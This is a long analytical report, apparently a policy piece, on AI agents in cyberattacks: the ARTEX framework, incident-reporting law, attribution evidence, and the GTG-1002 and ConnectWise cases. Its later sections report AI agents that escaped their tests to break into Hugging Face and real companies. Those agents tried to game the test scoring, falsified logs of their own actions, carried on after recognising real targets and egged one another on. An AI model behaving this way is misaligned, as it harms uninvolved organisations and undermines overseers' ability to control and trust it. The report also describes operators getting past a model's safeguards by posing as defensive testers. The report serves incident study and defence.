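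Canada also found agent activity of its own and said it might temporarily take some government web pages offline while it installed security updates. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, said there could be an "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous ones became cheap. Otto's account includes no German case, so her statement is a forecast rather than a report of a confirmed attack.

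Governments can depend on foreign companies as much as domestic ones for information about these attacks. Taiwan announced that it had suffered a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack. According to Just Security, the claim that AI agents had done everything from scouting to data theft came from Dream, an Israeli AI company.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It requires critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) explains. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations across 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

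CISA has repeatedly missed its target dates for the final rule on cyber incident reporting. The rule was due in autumn 2025 under the deadlines set out in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA moved its target to May 2026, then had to postpone public meetings planned for March and April because its parent department had run out of funding. Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) that this would delay the rule again.

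CISA held the meetings in June and said in July that it expected to finish the rule in September. On 4 September, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) still said only that the rule "may finally be taking shape". It remained unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026). By then, attackers had been using ARTEX for at least a month.

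Some sectors have separate rules. Since 2022, for example, US banks have had to notify their federal regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. In other sectors, a private company that finds an AI agent in its network may have no legal duty to tell CISA until the CIRCIA rule applies.

Even a finished rule would leave gaps. The act covers substantial incidents, so it would produce little information about failed attempts such as the 151,000 sign-ins Microsoft logged. Victims would describe the attacker's methods as far as they know them, but there is no separate question about AI. An attacker working at the fastest pace the FBI has reported could also gain privileged access to two dozen organisations, one after another, before the 72-hour deadline for the first report.

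Another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they give the government technical details of threats and defences, but does not require them to report anything. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* records that the act expired on 1 October 2025 and that Congress revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026. Companies had its protection during the ARTEX attacks only if Congress had extended it further. Without that protection, companies can still share information, but their lawyers may take longer to approve it or may remove useful details.

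### Where the claims in the ARTEX notice came from

The FBI's November FLASH relies heavily on information from companies, as its numbered references show. The table gives the likely origin of the notice's best-known findings.

| Claim in the FLASH | Reference numbers | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours | 2 | Microsoft |
| The ConnectWise attack involved more than 2,250 customer tenants | 2 | Microsoft |
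| Attackers stole data on about 67,000 people in South Korea | 6, 7, 8 | CrowdStrike, probably with others |
| More than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were visible online | 4 | Censys |
| Attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models | 7, 9 | Probably Check Point, among others |

At least three of the four headline figures therefore come from just two companies. Reference 2, which is Microsoft's, is also cited for the list of targeted sectors, the claim that ARTEX needs little human direction and the warning that defenders have little time to respond. Todd adds that the FBI's technical indicators include infrastructure from a campaign that Microsoft tracks as Storm-3358.

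A figure can also change on its way to officials. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), a post that Censys last updated on 9 November, reports 1,465 hosts running exposed copies. Four days later the FBI, citing the same research, wrote of "over 1,600" consoles. Both figures may be right, because one host can run more than one console and the count may have risen. But since one figure counts hosts and the other counts consoles, the difference of about 10% may not reflect growth.

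The notice's entries on the 110,000 directory items and the search for machines without Falcon have no reference numbers, so readers cannot tell whether FBI investigators saw this activity or learned of it from a company.

The FBI may have had other evidence when it cited a company. It may have checked the company's claim against its own cases, or even learned the same thing from a secret source and cited the company so that it could publish. The references show the minimum evidence behind a claim, which is still more than CISA provided for its "numerous incidents".

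### How one report can look like several

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when information seems to come from several sources but goes back to one. The three-hour figure is an example. Microsoft published it, and the FBI repeated it on 13 November. Four days later, *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) stated it as fact, without the FBI's reference number. Leatherman then used it in the Countershift video. CISA's alert links to the FLASH and to a Microsoft blog post on ARTEX, and the FBI's December announcement also refers readers to the FLASH.

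These many reports may all rest on a single set of observations. The repetition also makes errors harder to notice. Both gHale and Todd wrote that the attackers gained access to the ConnectWise customers' tenants, but both relied on the FBI, so their agreement is not evidence of whether these were compromises or only attempts.

Shared vocabulary can mislead in the same way, because two organisations that use the same unusual phrase may have read the same blog post. CISA's term "agentic offensive frameworks", for example, had already appeared on 30 October in the title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

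A warning adds evidence when the organisation issuing it reports something it saw for itself. CISA responded to incidents in US networks, and Switzerland, Italy and Canada reported cases of their own, so these count as further evidence. They may not be fully independent, though, because an agency that recognises ARTEX by the signs a company has published will repeat any mistake in those signs.

### What companies gain from publishing

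Many of the companies that supply this evidence sell protection against the threat they describe. Censys, which sells internet scanning, published *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026) on 12 November, a week after its count first appeared. The paper presents first-party internet scanning as essential to understanding such tools.

The experts in Todd's article also each drew attention to the part of the problem that his employer addresses. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, described ARTEX as a problem of identity and privilege. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, which sells software for finding flaws in code, stressed passwords that companies' own programmers had left in their code. The FBI's findings support both of them.

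Commercial interest affects which findings firms publish more than it affects whether those findings are true. A firm that invented an attack would risk its reputation, and rivals can check some claims, such as a count of exposed servers. But firms have little reason to report that they looked for AI agents in their customers' networks and found none. Officials who rely on published research will therefore hear more about dramatic cases than about periods when little happened.

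AI companies have mixed incentives to report misuse. A report can show that their monitoring works and that their models are powerful, but it also reveals that someone got past their safeguards. The government is also a customer. Just Security notes that the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in May 2026, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI in classified systems. CISA states in its alert that it does not endorse the companies or products it links to. CISA can rely less on the companies' published accounts by asking for the underlying logs, which would let its own analysts check how much of an attack the AI carried out.

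## How investigators judge that an AI agent ran an attack

Even with full logs, an investigator must separately establish whether the attacker used AI, how much of the attack the AI carried out alone, and who was behind it. Evidence that nearly settles one of these questions can be useless for another. For instance, the word "artex" in a server log is a good reason to think that someone used ARTEX, but investigators can't infer from it whether a person approved each step, and they can infer almost nothing about who that person was.

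The ratings in this table are rough and assume that nobody has faked the evidence.

| Evidence | Did the attacker use AI? | How much did the AI do alone? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed and bursts of activity | Weak, because scripts are fast too | Weak | None |
| Quick, sensible changes to failed requests | Moderate | Moderate, for those steps only | None |
| Tool names in logs and files | Strong | None | Very weak |
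| The attacker's own server | Strong | Strong if it holds the operator's instructions | Moderate to strong |
| The AI provider's records | Very strong | Strong for work on that provider's models | Moderate, because accounts may be stolen |
| Network addresses and habits familiar from earlier attacks | None | None | Moderate, and stronger in combination |

### Signs that an attacker used AI

Speed gets the most attention in the warnings but is poor evidence of AI. When Storm-0940 was guessing passwords in October, failed sign-ins peaked at 2,900 a minute, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. At that rate, about 48 a second, a conventional program is making the guesses rather than a language model generating each one, and attackers had such programs long before AI agents existed. An agent may have started the program,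 but a person could have done so with a single command.

A slower pace can be stronger evidence of an AI agent than a very fast one. *ARTEX Intrusions*, by Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers and accounts, describes more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. A script would normally run commands much faster, and a person could hardly read the output and type the next command that quickly for an hour. The pace fits a model that reads each result before acting, but it would also fit a script with built-in pauses, so an analyst has to check whether each command depended on the previous result.

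The best sign of AI that a victim's own logs can contain is a series of requests in which each change makes sense only as a response to the website's last message. Suppose the parcel company's website rejects a request because a date is in the wrong format. An agent corrects the date within seconds. When the website then replies that the agent's account isn't allowed to see that record, the agent requests a different one.

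IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarises similar behaviour that the security firm Wiz saw in October attacks on software suppliers. Minutes after first contact, the attacker downloaded the code behind a supplier's website and then requested internal pages whose names appeared only in that code. When a login page began to limit attempts, the attacker moved to another page on the same host. A programmer who had foreseen these situations could have written a script to handle them, so the case for an agent gets stronger as the attacker gets past more obstacles, especially ones unique to one victim.

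Tool names are stronger evidence when they are genuine. The FBI warned that attackers can change the obvious labels, and someone could also add the word "artex" to an ordinary attack to send investigators after the wrong people. Besides "artex", Huntress lists recurring strings and "intent IDs", apparently the framework's internal labels for its tasks, which an attacker would have to know about to remove. Wiz cautioned that other software uses many of the labels on Wiz's list, so searching for them alone would produce many false alarms.

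Data from an attacker's server is much stronger evidence. ARTEX keeps a shared record of the systems it has found and what it has learned about them, and investigators can compare that record with a victim's logs. If the server sent a request to the parcel company at 14:03:10 and the company received the same request in the same second, there is little doubt which software was responsible. The AI provider's records, where they exist, are even stronger evidence because they can show that a model chose a command and why.

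### False alarms and missed agents

Even a fairly reliable sign can mislead if AI-run attacks are a small share of the total. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 intrusions, of which agents ran 50. Sudden bursts of traffic occur in 40 of those 50, but also in 95 of the other 950, where attackers used scripts. An analyst who attributes every burst to an agent will label 135 intrusions as AI-run, and only 40 of those labels, about 30%, will be correct.

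The analyst could instead accept only cases with the word "artex" in the logs. If this test picks out 20 of the 50 agent-run intrusions, plus one in which somebody planted the word, 95% of the accepted cases are correct, but the analyst has missed 30 agent-run intrusions. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to isolate a computer can tolerate false alarms, while an agency about to tell the public that AI ran an attack should prefer the stricter test.

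Authorised testers also cause false alarms because they use the same frameworks as attackers. A security team may spend hours investigating an apparent AI-run break-in before learning that another department hired the testers.

A slow, careful agent is the most likely to escape notice. Agents don't tire (Wiz recorded sessions of 24 to 30 hours), so an attacker loses little by running one slowly. An agent that spread its requests over weeks and identified itself as an ordinary browser would lack most of the signs in the FBI's announcements. Investigators can also miss AI's role when a model writes a script beforehand and a person runs it, because the victim's logs show only the script.

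The known cases lean towards attackers who used AI heavily and carelessly. The FBI describes ARTEX traffic as "forensically noisy", meaning it leaves many traces. Anthropic noticed the group described in its November 2025 report because the attack went on for so long. It might not have noticed a group that made fewer requests.

### How much the AI did alone

To judge how autonomous an attack was, investigators have to work out which decisions people made, and those decisions leave few traces on a victim's network. An agent that stops for 40 minutes before using an administrator's password may be waiting for its operator's approval, but it may also have hit a usage limit on its model account or be busy with another victim. Activity through the night is also weak evidence of autonomy, because human operators can work in shifts or live in another time zone.

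The most useful evidence is the instructions the attacker gave the AI agent. A single instruction such as "Get the customer records" followed by six hours of activity suggests that the agent worked largely on its own, while 200 short orders over the same period suggest that a person was directing it. The instructions are stored on the attacker's server and in the AI provider's records, which victims usually can't see, so a victim who reports that an attack was "fully autonomous" is usually inferring this from its speed.

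### Attribution to a group

Finding ARTEX does little to narrow the list of suspects. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Sleet" for North Korean groups, "Typhoon" for Chinese groups and "Storm" for groups it is still learning about. The list includes hackers from at least two governments, but not criminals such as the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks.

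Investigators look for links to earlier attacks, such as network addresses, choice of victims and working habits. Addresses are useful but go out of date. Constantin reported an FBI warning that cloud companies reassign them, so an address that belonged to an attacker in October may belong to an unrelated business in December.

AI agents may also make working habits less useful for identifying groups. Analysts have long recognised groups partly by their favourite commands and the order they use them in. If a framework chooses the commands, two unrelated groups using the same framework and model could look alike. Their choice of victims and use of stolen data would still reflect each group's goals.

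### The GTG-1002 case

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of an AI-run attack, written by Anthropic, the company that hosted the model. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group misusing Claude Code. It called the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

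The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers got into roughly one target in six.

The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it found. Nearly all its tools were ordinary open-source ones.

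People still made a few important decisions. They entered the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials on sensitive systems, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes approving what to copy.

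#### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic estimated that the AI independently carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's "tactical" work, meaning hands-on steps such as scanning a network or testing a password. The figure does not measure the AI's share of the important decisions or how the attack compared in quality with a human one.

Anthropic attributes 10% to 20% of the campaign's "total effort" to people, an estimate based on the pace of the activity and the number and pattern of requests. The company does not explain whether it counted requests, hours or completed tasks, and the choice can change the result a great deal. If agents make 5,000 requests while a person gives 12 approvals, the AI's share by count is 99.8%, even if every approval decided what happened next. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the operator accounts for 1% to 14% of the combined time, mostly below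 the campaign-wide estimate, which may include preparation or use another unit.

The records also omit work that people did outside Claude. Anthropic could see requests to Claude, but not how long the operators spent building the framework, discussing targets or checking results on their own machines. They probably did a lot of checking, because Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Any time the operators spent on these tasks would make their share of the work larger than the records show.

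Anthropic writes that the pace "proves" the use of an autonomous model. At its peak the campaign sustained several operations a second, too fast for a person to have typed each request. But the framework, conventional software that people had designed in advance, handled part of the sequencing by tracking the attack and moving it from phase to phase. Anthropic's other argument is more specific to AI. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

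#### The objections

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes three complaints from outside experts. Some doubted the campaign's effectiveness, given Claude's fabrications, and some pointed to the poor quality of AI-written malware. Others argued that Anthropic should have explained more about how the operation worked and released details defenders could use, such as sample prompts.

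Anthropic had acknowledged in its report that the AI invented results, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The invented results weaken the claim that the AI was a capable attacker, but not the claim that it did most of the work, because an agent can work alone and still do some of the work badly. The complaint about malware matters less, because the group relied on existing tools. Just Security replied to the doubters that this was only the beginning, and that better models would make the same methods more effective.

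The request for more detail is harder to answer because the report contains no sample prompts, network addresses or request logs. Anthropic told authorities, industry partners and some affected organisations what it had found, so they may have received evidence that the public did not. Outside researchers can see that the account is coherent and comes from the company best placed to know, but they cannot recalculate the 80 to 90 percent figure.

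According to Just Security, Anthropic had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but the report gives no evidence for this. A foreign intelligence service would choose targets like these, though a criminal group planning to sell the data might choose many of them too. The published evidence strongly supports the claim that AI was used. The figure for the AI's share of the work is a reasonable estimate by an informed party, but readers have to take the group's identity on trust.

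### The ConnectWise compromise

In the ConnectWise case, most of the public evidence comes from companies that could see the attacker's sign-ins. ConnectWise Cloud Backup copies customers' Microsoft 365 email and files, so its application needs standing permission inside each customer's tenant. Anyone who holds the application's credentials can sign in to those tenants without deceiving an employee.

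Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the attack to Storm-0940 on 21 October. The group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since at least September. After four days of failed password guessing, it turned to ConnectWise on 15 October. ConnectWise suspended the service two days later.

#### How many tenants the attackers entered

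Storm-0940 attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, but Microsoft did not disclose how many the group entered, according to Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*. In a partial count, Huntress saw sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants, and the attacker appeared to get into more than 300 of them. Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, told Burke that in some of these cases the application was not present, so a sign-in that looked successful had not necessarily given access to anything. Applying Huntress's rate of about 30% to all 2,250 tenants would give about 675 successes, but this estimate would be unreliable because Huntress's customers may not be typical and some of the 300 were not real successes.

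Some intrusions clearly went further. Kapko reports that Microsoft found agents had explored the directory in several customers' tenants, added credentials that would let them return, and changed privileged roles. These changes can survive after ConnectWise repairs its own application. They are good evidence of compromise but not of data theft, which ConnectWise was investigating when Burke's article appeared.

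The often-repeated rate of 2,900 sign-ins a minute adds little to this. Kapko gives it as the peak rate of the password guessing, which had ended by 14 October, but also quotes Microsoft using it for the attempts on the 2,250 tenants. Both may have peaked at the same rate, or one figure may have been used for both. At that rate, the attackers could have tried every tenant once in 47 seconds, whether or not the attempts succeeded.

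#### What the under-three-hours figure covers

*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, the group went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours in "multiple instances". Greig gives this figure in an account of the group's breaches since September, so some of these attacks may have been unrelated to ConnectWise.

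Only successful attacks have a finishing time, so the measurement excludes failed attempts, which Microsoft said made up most of the group's targeting. It would be wrong to tell the parcel company that it has three hours from the first suspicious request, because most such requests lead nowhere and a few may lead to a break-in weeks later.

The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. An application with broad permissions may already provide privileged access, so the time may partly reflect how much customers had allowed ConnectWise's software to do. To measure what ARTEX added, an analyst would need the group's times against similar targets from before it adopted the tool. The speed is at least plausible for an agent, since Claude went from scanning a target to exploring its internal services in one to four hours in Anthropic's timed example from a year earlier.

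#### Whether an agent ran it

The password guessing before the compromise looks surprisingly unintelligent. Greig reports more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone. Almost 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response, meaning the account was refusing further attempts, and 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failures. An agent that reads the responses should notice that an account is locked. Most likely, an agent or a person started a conventional guessing tool and left it running. Investigators who saw only this phase would have had little reason to suspect AI.

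The later activity is more persuasive, because the agents carried out different operations in different tenants after signing in. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found its own data consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove the attack, and described the activity as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". This is a modest claim, and a skilled person with good scripts might have left similar traces. But the description is probably more accurate than attributing the attack to AI alone or hackers alone, since scripts provided the volume, agents chose many of the steps and a person gave direction.

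#### Why Microsoft named Storm-0940

Microsoft connected the attack to Storm-0940 through network addresses. Greig reports that the addresses ConnectWise had published as used in the compromise matched ones from Microsoft's investigations of the group. The password guessing and the compromise happened within days of each other, which left little time for the addresses to pass to someone else.

The group's habits support the same conclusion. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), Storm-0940 has stolen data since 2021, usually by guessing passwords and then adding its own credentials to applications that a victim already trusts. It did both in October. Matching addresses and a familiar method are stronger evidence together than either is alone, although other groups use the same method.

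Wiz also found an overlap with Storm-0940 in its study of attacks on software suppliers. This is only partly independent support, because Microsoft had attributed three of the addresses on Wiz's list to the group. Microsoft calls Storm-0940 "China state-aligned", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording for GTG-1002 and leaves open whether the government ordered the attack, paid for it or merely benefited.

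### Who made the decisions in each case

Both attacks belong at level 3 on the autonomy scale, where AI runs most of the attack with a human in charge, but the evidence for this rating is much more complete for GTG-1002.

| Decision | GTG-1002 | Storm-0940 at ConnectWise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People | Probably people, as in other documented campaigns |
| Looking for ways in | AI | AI agents with conventional tools |
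| Starting the break-in | AI proposed it and a person approved | Unclear |
| Using stolen credentials | AI tested them, and people approved access to sensitive systems | Agents signed in to tenants, but any human approval is unclear |
| Securing a way back in | AI, after a person had approved the break-in | AI agents, in some tenants |
| Choosing which data to take | AI sorted it and a person approved | Unclear |

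The AI's level of autonomy changed during the GTG-1002 campaign. People did nearly everything at the start, the AI did most of the work in the middle, and Anthropic found signs that the operators later handed their access to other teams. In an earlier case that Anthropic described in summer 2025, people directed the operation throughout. Microsoft likewise says that people keep control of objectives, targets and deployment in less autonomous uses of AI, such as when North Korean workers use it to invent identities and get remote jobs.

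The biggest gap in the ConnectWise case is how the application's credentials were stolen, since the theft made every other step possible. Kapko, Greig and Burke do not explain whether an agent found them, a person stole them or the group bought them from someone else. If a person obtained them, the agents only used them to sign in quickly to many systems, but if an agent found them unaided, the attack was considerably more autonomous than the sign-in figures suggest. Evidence from the server where Storm-0940 ran ARTEX would probably settle the question, and records from whichever company hosted its model might too.

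## When no human attacker gives the orders

At level 4 of the autonomy scale, an agent doing a legitimate job breaks into a system without anyone asking for or wanting the break-in. The ConnectWise break-in was different because someone wanted it, however much of the work the agents did. AI companies disclosed several level 4 cases in 2026. Just Security described that summer's incidents as accidents and "warning shots" because the damage was limited and people could learn from it.

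### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 an intruder ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, took credentials for its cloud and messaging services, and copied four private code repositories. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them.

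OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off many of its usual safeguards because the test measures what a model can do without them. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

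OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks had been made impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks kept trying. They began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet and looked for help there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools that it calls "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts.

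The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read that the scoring program also checked how an agent got its flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI began investigating an alert about its internal network and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped the companies realise on 20 July that they were probably investigating the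 same incident.

The harm included the exposure of a limited amount of private data, some of which the agents copied to public pages. They also modified a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into a total of three real organisations in six of those runs. Each model was doing a hacking exercise against an invented target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open.

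In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application.

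The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the targets were real but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

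The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims it had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing. Other organisations may therefore have had similar intrusions without knowing it.

A milder case became public in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

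IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that another Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The same disclosure covered models that exploited basic software flaws to run commands. Only the exploits resemble hacking, so a count of "rogue agent" incidents may include many events without any intrusion.

The rate of unintended hacking is hard to estimate. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, while METR's 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of tens of thousands of agents. But more than half of the agents that found the message board joined the attack. A low rate in tests of single agents is a poor guide to what a large group will do when its agents can influence one another.

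Most of the known break-ins also happened in tests where the model's task was to hack something. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) notes that these cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test frontier models. The visa form case is better evidence about everyday use, because that agent was only assigned paperwork.

### Motive, attribution and deterrence

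Investigators ask about motive because they can better predict the next target if they know whether the attacker wants, for example, money or secrets. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold material about a test, and the data they took was of little use for anything else. An analyst who knew only what data was taken might reasonably have suspected a rival AI company.

Technical attribution worked quite well, since Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. But tracing an attack to a company normally suggests that someone there ordered it, and in this case nobody had. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly addresses people who break in knowingly or intentionally, so it doesn't easily apply to a company whose software broke in against its wishes.

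A guilty party, such as a government caught spying, could also blame a runaway agent. The victim's logs might look the same whether or not anyone had ordered the intrusion, so the best evidence would again be the operator's instructions.

Deterrence depends on someone weighing the consequences before acting. The threat of prosecution or sanctions can influence Storm-0940's operators, but it has no obvious way to influence an agent trying to get a better test score, though it can make the company behind the agent more careful. The agents' behaviour depends more on their training and environment. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after a fellow agent posted "GO".

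### The case for calling it an ordinary failure

Anthropic considers its July incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. On this view, familiar remedies apply, such as checking network connections, stating which systems are off limits and reading the logs. InfoQ (2026) reported that some commentators suspected the "rogue AI" label was hype for escapes from test environments and partners' configuration errors. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that both companies' models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tests rather than pursuing independent goals.

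OpenAI's follow-up experiments support part of this argument. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also had a system to monitor models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company believes the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

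But a configuration error explains only how an agent could reach a stranger's network. A conventional test program with the same open connection would not have used it. The argument is also weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's agents had no open connection and exploited previously unknown flaws to get out. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more frequent while it trained a predecessor of the research model, and that training had reinforced them. Fixing the network would not remove that tendency.

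Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* describes official guidance that recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for the causes of an incident in the system as a whole. METR, according to The Decoder, wants companies to log these incidents and study the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training produced them. In the OpenAI case, investigators could use the first method to study why early alerts didn't stop the test, and METR's approach to study why the agents kept trying.

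### The Five Eyes guidance

The May guidance on installing AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, came out before any of these incidents became public. CISA and the NSA issued it with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The law firm Reed Smith says the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own tools, permissions and memory.

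Its central advice, as quoted by TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For example, an organisation might accept a slower agent whose actions it can undo.

ExecutiveGov lists the guidance's five types of risk, which the parcel company's office agent from the earlier example can illustrate. The agent can open old documents that it doesn't need for a delivery report (privilege). Someone left an administrator's password in one of them (design and configuration). The agent uses the password instead of reporting that it is stuck (behaviour). It passes the customer records to a second agent, which emails them to a supplier (structure). Afterwards, nobody can tell who was responsible for either agent (accountability). Fixing any one of the first three problems would have prevented the break-in.

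### The October practices in one incident

The White House responded quickly to the visa applications. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House was requiring AI companies to report such incidents. The administration called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was assigned to design a reporting process.

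NIST, NSA and CISA followed on 16 October with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments used for AI tests.

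The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that an agent's operator did not instruct and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. If an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Investigators therefore have to rule out a hijacking before they use the term. The agencies also define near-misses as events that carried a foreseeable risk of such an incident but did not become one.

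The OpenAI case can show how the ten practices would work in sequence, although the agencies wrote them with the summer's incidents already public.

- **Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Before a test, the developer limits what agents can reach, tells them what is out of bounds and builds a fast way to stop them. It also agrees how to score an incident's severity. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a network alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. An agreed severity score might have led to a different decision.
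- **Detect (3 and 4).** The developer monitors for unexpected activity and makes sure the monitors themselves are reliable. This matters because METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.
- **Respond (5 and 6).** Staff save the evidence and shut the activity down. After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.
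- **Recover (7).** The developer verifies and strengthens containment before it restarts the agents. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Following this practice would probably have done the most to protect Hugging Face.
- **Report (8 to 10).** The developer contacts the affected parties, notifies the government and informs the public. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, made a public statement a day later and published its technical report on 26 August. Early notice to the government could also save the FBI from searching for a foreign attacker who doesn't exist.

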